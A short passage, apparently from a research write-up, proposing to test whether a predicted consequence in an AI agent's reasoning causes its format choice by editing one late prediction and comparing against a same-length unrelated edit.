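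Editing the agent's reasoning could then show whether a predicted consequence caused the choice. Researchers could change one late prediction, such as whether the format will meet the final requirement, rather than delete the deeper analysis. They would make the change before the agent has drawn a conclusion from the prediction, leave the earlier paragraphs as they were, and let the agent continue reasoning. If the agent switched formats more often after this edit than after an unrelated edit of the same length, the prediction would have affected its choice.
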